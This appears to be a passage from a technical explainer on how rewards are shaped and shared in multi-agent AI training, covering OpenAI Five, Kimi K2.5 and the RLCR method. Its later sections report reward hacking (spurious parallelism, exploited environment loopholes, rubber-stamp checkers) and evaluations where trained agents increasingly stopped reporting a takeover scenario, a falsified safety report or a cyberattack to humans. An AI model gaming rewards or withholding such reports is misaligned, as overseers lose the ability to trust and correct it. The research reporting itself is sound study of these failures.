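Some systems also automate the outer score. In Su and colleagues' CARD, a language model judges whether an agent's behaviour matches the stated goal. This removes the need for a hand-written score, but the model's errors become part of the goal. In MARS-RA, by contrast, the judge affects only the potentials, and a separate task reward defines success.

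Su and colleagues also cite DeepSeek-R1 as evidence for goals stated in language. But programs checked that model's answers, so it is better evidence for the value of a reliable task score.

An experiment proposed by Su and colleagues shows how hard it is to avoid choosing numerical weights by hand. After 300,000 training steps, they would announce that "safety is now paramount", and a language model would rewrite the reward accordingly. To measure whether the agents had adapted, they would score them by 0.3 times speed plus 0.7 times safety. The announcement doesn't specify those weights, so a person still has to choose them.

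## How are rewards set in the largest trained multi-agent systems?

Most of the experiments so far used small networks and quick simulations, so researchers could compare many rewards. This is rarely practical in a very large training run. OpenAI Five, the team that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019, trained for ten months with a reward that its developers wrote at the start of the project and hardly changed.

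### OpenAI Five and its "team spirit"

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes each try to destroy a structure in the other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, during which each hero makes roughly 20,000 decisions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that rewards for events during the game were important for successful training.

OpenAI Five's developers chose its rewards from their own knowledge of Dota 2. A win was worth 5, a hero's death −1, each unit of gold 0.006 and each point of experience 0.002. At these rates, 833 gold was worth as much as winning. Killing an enemy hero had a reward of −0.6 because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, and the deduction kept the total from getting too large.

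Under such a scheme, two teams could both earn high rewards by leaving each other alone and gathering gold. To prevent this, the program subtracted the opposing team's reward from each team's own, so a team gained only when it earned more than its opponent.

Most of the events happen to a single hero. If each hero kept its own rewards, it would have no reason to give up gold, or its life, for a teammate. If the five shared everything, each would face the same noise as the parcel robots. OpenAI's solution was to move gradually from the first arrangement to the second. Write ρᵢ for hero i's own reward, ρ̄ for the average over the five heroes, and τ for a number between 0 and 1 called team spirit. Hero i learned from

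rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

OpenAI's 2018 announcement of the system describes τ rising from 0 to 1 over the course of training.

Suppose one hero earns 1 and the others earn nothing. At τ = 0, it keeps the whole 1. At τ = 0.5, it gets 0.6 and each teammate gets 0.1, and at τ = 1 all five get 0.2. The total is always 1, so the joint policy with the highest total reward is the same at every τ. What changes is whether a single hero wants to play its part. If a hero can die, at a cost of 1, to let a teammate earn 3, its own reward for doing so is

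−(1 − τ) + 0.4τ = 1.4τ − 1

This is positive only when τ is above about 0.71. Early in training, a hero could therefore use rewards that were clearly its own to learn to stay alive and collect gold, and later it could learn when to give up its life or gold.

OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, 2–0. It then played 7,257 games against the public and won 99.4% of them, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 games that the human players abandoned. These results show that the reward as a whole was good enough, but not how much team spirit contributed. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that they chose many details, including some major ones, without fully testing them because each experiment was so expensive.

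The network learned from scratch, starting with random weights and playing against itself. It still had a good deal of help, because it received about 16,000 numbers from the game at each step instead of a screen image, and hand-written scripts chose which items to buy.

### Kimi K2.5's bonuses for using helpers

The large multi-agent systems of 2026 consist of language models, which don't start reinforcement learning from scratch. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, builds on a model with about a trillion parameters that had been trained on 15 trillion tokens. It could already read instructions, search the web and write code, so reinforcement learning only had to teach it when to delegate work.

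In a mode called Agent Swarm, one copy of the model acts as coordinator. It can split a task into subtasks and create helper agents that work on them at the same time. Kimi Team (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, give the coordinator's reward as

r = λ₁ × r(parallel) + λ₂ × r(finish) + r(performance)

The first term rewards the coordinator for creating helpers, and the second depends on the share of subtasks that the helpers finish. The last term is the task reward, which scores the final result. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ fall to zero during training.

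The bonus for creating helpers is meant to prevent what the Kimi Team call serial collapse, in which the coordinator goes back to doing everything itself. Suppose the coordinator solves 70% of a type of task alone, but only 60% with helpers because it initially divides the work badly. With only the task reward, it would learn to stop creating helpers before it learned to use them well. A bonus of 0.2 for creating them raises its average reward with helpers to 0.8, so it keeps practising. If practice raises its success rate with helpers to 85%, it will keep using them after the bonus is gone. If the rate stays at 60%, it should go back to working alone once the bonus falls below 0.1.

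But a bonus for creating helpers encourages the coordinator to create many of them without dividing the work sensibly. The Kimi Team call this spurious parallelism and class it as reward hacking. The bonus for finished subtasks is meant to prevent it. If twenty helpers get vague instructions and only four finish, the finish rate is 0.2, while four helpers with clear instructions can reach 1. A coordinator could still collect both bonuses by handing out trivial subtasks that every helper is sure to finish. Only the task reward discourages this, and it is the sole reward left once the bonus weights reach zero.

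This is dynamic reward shaping, since the weights change while the coordinator learns, but it has no potential function. The coordinator keeps the bonus for a helper whatever happens afterwards, so the bonuses can change which policy is best while they last. Fading them out removes this effect, but the coordinator may have stopped exploring by then.

Potential-based shaping would have been safe throughout but useless here, because it helps an agent that learns step by step, and the training algorithm scores each attempt as a whole. The model attempts each task several times, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. All the attempts start from the same task, so shaping would change their totals by the same amount, and subtracting the average would remove the change.

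### Why the helpers stay frozen

Only the coordinator learns. The helpers are copies of earlier versions of the model with fixed weights. The Kimi Team says training the helpers too would make it unclear which agent deserved credit for a result and would make training unstable.

If ten helpers contribute to a wrong answer, perhaps only one of them misread a web page, but a shared reward would discourage all ten. Likewise, a right answer doesn't mean that every helper was right. Freezing the helpers avoids the need to assign credit among them. The training program treats their reports as observations, like the text of a web page. The coordinator is then a single agent in an environment that doesn't change as it learns, except when larger helper models replace the small ones.

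Freezing the helpers removes only the problem of dividing credit between agents. The coordinator still makes many decisions before it receives a single result, and training has to determine which of them affected that result. The helpers also can't improve, for example by learning to write reports that are easier for the coordinator to use.

The Kimi Team encourage speed through a limit on "critical steps" rather than through any of the three reward terms. Critical steps are the coordinator's own steps plus those of the slowest helper in each group. If the coordinator takes one step to create three helpers, which then need 10, 12 and 30 steps, the total is 31. Splitting the longest job into two 15-step halves would reduce the total to 16, while adding ten idle helpers would not reduce it at all. The limit applies in both training and evaluation, so there is still a reason to divide work well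 after both bonuses are gone.

The table shows the model's scores on two tests of web research. In BrowseComp, the model must find hard-to-find facts, and in WideSearch it must gather large collections of facts. The middle column shows the scores for a single agent that can clear old material from its limited working memory.

| Test | One agent | One agent, clearing its memory | With helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
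| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 74.9% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch | 72.7% | not reported | 79.0% |

Each helper has its own working memory, so the fairer comparison on BrowseComp is with the middle column, where the gain is 3.5 points rather than 17.8. Helpers also cut the time for broad searches by a factor of up to 4.5. These figures compare two ways of running the trained model, so they don't show how well the coordinator would have learned without either bonus.

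### One reward for a whole organisation

The company General Reasoning took the opposite approach and trained every agent on the same reward. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) call this method reinforcement learning from collective rewards (RLCR) in *Avalon-M1*. A "CEO" agent reads the task and hires the specialists it needs, up to eight. The agents share files and a message board, and each can read everything its teammates have written. They all run on the same 120-billion-parameter network, so they differ only in their instructions and what they have read so far.

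During training, sixteen organisations attempt the same task. The program adds up the rewards each organisation's agents receive, without discounting, and compares the total with the group's average. If the total is above average, every token that any of the organisation's agents wrote becomes more likely, and if it is below, every token becomes less likely. A specialist that contributed nothing to a success gets the same credit as the one that solved the problem.

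This is the same problem the parcel robots had, but with up to nine agents and runs of several hours. The noise can average out, because useful habits turn up more often in good organisations than in bad ones, while useless habits turn up about equally often in both. Large batches help, and each update drew on 200 groups of runs at first and up to 900 later. Training only one network also helps, since whatever one specialist learns is available to all. Zarov and colleagues cite earlier cooperative tasks where agents trained on the team's reward alone did as well as those trained with methods built to divide credit. This fits the 2025 comparison of algorithms, in which MAPPO did far better than COMA.

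RLCR also needs an incentive for its agents to use each other. Kimi K2.5 gives its coordinator a bonus for creating helpers, while RLCR penalises an organisation for each specialist in its budget that it doesn't hire. If an organisation with a budget of eight specialists hires five, the penalty is three times a weight that Zarov and colleagues set for each environment. A fifth of the runs have a budget of zero, so the model also practises working alone.

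The other incentive is a time limit. An organisation keeps only the reward it has earned when time runs out, so working in parallel helps if it gets more done by then, and meetings use up time that could have earned reward. This works only if a half-finished task can be scored, for example by the share of software tests passed so far or the points in a game. The limit rose from two hours at the start of training to just over five at the end. Two organisations that earn the same total before the deadline get the same reward, even if one finishes hours earlier, whereas a discount factor would have favoured the faster one.

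The model started with the prior knowledge of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super base model, and first learned to imitate 38,374 examples produced by another model, GLM-5.2. RLCR then trained it for 200 steps in 147 environments. Its average score across 16 tests and four sizes of organisation rose from 46.3% to 51.8%.

### Does the organisation beat one agent?

An organisation of nine agents writes far more text than one agent, so a higher score might come from the extra text alone. Zarov and colleagues therefore added two comparisons. In one, a single agent had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the organisation. In the other, eight agents worked separately and another copy of the model picked one of their answers.

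| Test | One agent | Up to two hires | Up to eight hires | One agent, as many tokens as eight hires | Eight separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs (IMO-ProofBench) | 23.8% | 43.7% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| Professional tasks (JobBench) | 21.4% | 30.3% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Internal) | 19.3% | 29.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Pro, hard) | 27.5% | 35.3% | 23.5% | 29.4% | 25.5% |
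| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 48.3% | 46.1% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |

The organisation with eight places beat the single agent on 12 of 16 tests and scored 3.6 points higher on average across all 16. On those 12 tests, a single agent made to write as much as the organisation recovered about four fifths of the gain. The separate agents came within a point of the organisation on average. They did better at web research, where at least one of eight attempts often succeeds and the model can pick out the right answer. They did worse on JobBench, where the work has to be divided.

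The organisation's clear advantage is speed. It took about a third as long as the single agent to write the same amount, and just over half as long as the separate agents, which had to wait for the slowest attempt and then for the selection.

Larger organisations did not always do better. On the software repairs, having two hires improved results, but having eight made them worse. In KellyBench, a betting task, the single agent lost 4.4% of its money and the eight-hire organisation lost 22.8%. The penalty for empty places may be partly responsible, because it taught the model to fill its organisation whether or not the task needed that many agents.

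About 90% of the training tokens came from runs with several agents, so the model may be weaker when working alone than one trained only alone. Two other models, which had not trained in this kind of organisation, scored lower on most tests when working in one than when working alone. Zarov and colleagues suggest that this may be simply because the tools were unfamiliar to those models.

The agents also developed habits that nobody had rewarded directly. In software projects, the share of hires with the title of lead engineer rose from about 1% to 11%. These leads did more building than managing, and made twice as many tool calls for production work as other specialists. The other specialists sent their work to the leads and read what the leads were doing. The share of organisations in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%, and the share in which a specialist planned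 or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%.

These results show that a shared reward can be enough to train a useful organisation, but not that it is the best choice. Zarov and colleagues present RLCR as a baseline for further study of how organisations of agents learn.

### Finer credit for language models

Several other designs from 2026 divide the credit among the agents. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* that a shared reward makes training noisier and encourages agents to leave the work to others. Their method estimates how much each agent added to the result and trains the agent on that estimate. The difference reward is based on the same idea.

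*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, which adds three rewards together. All the agents share the first, which is for the accuracy of the final answer, so an agent whose contribution is hard to detect can still learn from it. Each agent receives a second reward based on its Shapley value (its average contribution over all the orders in which the team could have formed). The third encourages efficient use of tools such as web search. SHARP then compares each agent's result with results from other attempts at the same task, much as RLCR does for whole organisations.

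An exact Shapley value for RLCR's nine agents would need scores for up to 512 groups. At five hours per group, that is more than three months of running time for a single task. Sampling or a learned estimate would take much less time but introduce errors, while a shared reward needs no extra runs.

Rewards can also be given for parts of a message. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes discussions in which each agent knows something the others don't. A single message may contain a useful fact, a repetition and a question, so the method gives separate rewards for sharing information and for requesting it, and applies each to the words that produced it. A third reward scores the answers that agents give in private.

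At each turn, the model writes several candidate messages from the same conversation. The program scores them all and picks one at random to continue the discussion. Everything else is the same, so any difference in score is due to the message. COMA makes a similar comparison, but uses a critic's estimates instead of scored alternatives.

Early in training, the model may hardly ever ask a useful question, and a reward can't reinforce behavior that never occurs. So when a question would be the best thing to say, the program adds a few examples for the model to imitate. Even a pretrained model can have the same problem as in the chain of twenty states, and here demonstrations solve it.

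### What a shared reward leaves out

Anything that earns no reward may fade during training. Zarov and colleagues found an example when they tested versions of their model from different stages of training in three invented situations. In the first, a group of agents could take control from a human committee. In the second, engineers were asked to sign a falsified safety report. In the third, other agents pressed the group to join a cyberattack.

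Throughout training, no agent took control or joined the attack, and at least 99% of the engineers refused to sign. But the agents became less likely to tell anyone. After 50 training steps, the agents in every run of the first situation reported a concern to an independent inspector. From step 100 on, at most 7% of runs included such a report or an appeal to the committee. In the cyberattack, the share of runs with a report to the responsible humans fell from 77% to zero. In the case of the falsified safety report, the share of engineers who told the regulator fell from 68% to below 40%, recovered fully by step 190 and ended at 53%.

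Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting to outsiders declined because training never rewarded it. That is plausible, since reporting takes time and there is a deadline, but their experiments don't isolate the cause. They plan to try rewarding such reports.

A shared reward did not make the agents trust each other in other settings either. In a stag hunt, eight agents each choose between a hare, which guarantees a payoff of 4, and a stag, which gives a higher payoff but only if at least six of them choose it. The share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56% during training. In their written reasoning, the agents focused more on the risk that others wouldn't join in, but they did not reason more selfishly. The same risk is why the agents in the game with a penalty of −100 settled for 2.

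The agents also played a game in which each could give money to a common fund. They gave 81% of what they had at training step 100, 31% at step 150, and about half by the end of training. When they could punish those who gave too little, they gave 94–97% at every stage. Training had made them good at cooperating when cooperation was rewarded or enforced, as it was under their shared reward.

A shared reward also means that if one specialist finds a leaked solution, the organisation's total goes up and the program reinforces everything that all nine agents wrote. Zarov and colleagues found problems in nearly all the public environments they used, including loopholes that agents could exploit, and had to repair them.

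### Agents that check and copy each other

One defence is to have agents check each other's work, but the checkers also need a suitable reward. In an RLCR organisation, a reviewer shares the total reward, so it gains from catching a bug but has no incentive to object to a trick that raises the score.

With a separate reward for correct verdicts, a checker can score well without examining the work. If 90% of the submitted work is correct, a checker that approves everything is right 90% of the time. Rewarding the checker for evidence encourages it to examine the work, but this reward is still a proxy, and the checker could learn to cite evidence that has little to do with the question.

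The decline in reporting to humans developed over 200 steps of training and is part of the model's weights, so every new copy has it. But a new copy starts without any trick that an agent has only read about in a teammate's messages.

But training can make such a trick permanent. In a system like RLCR, where every agent can read its teammates' work, when one agent discovers a trick during a training run, the others may copy it within hours. If the trick raises the organisation's score, the next update makes it more likely in every later organisation.
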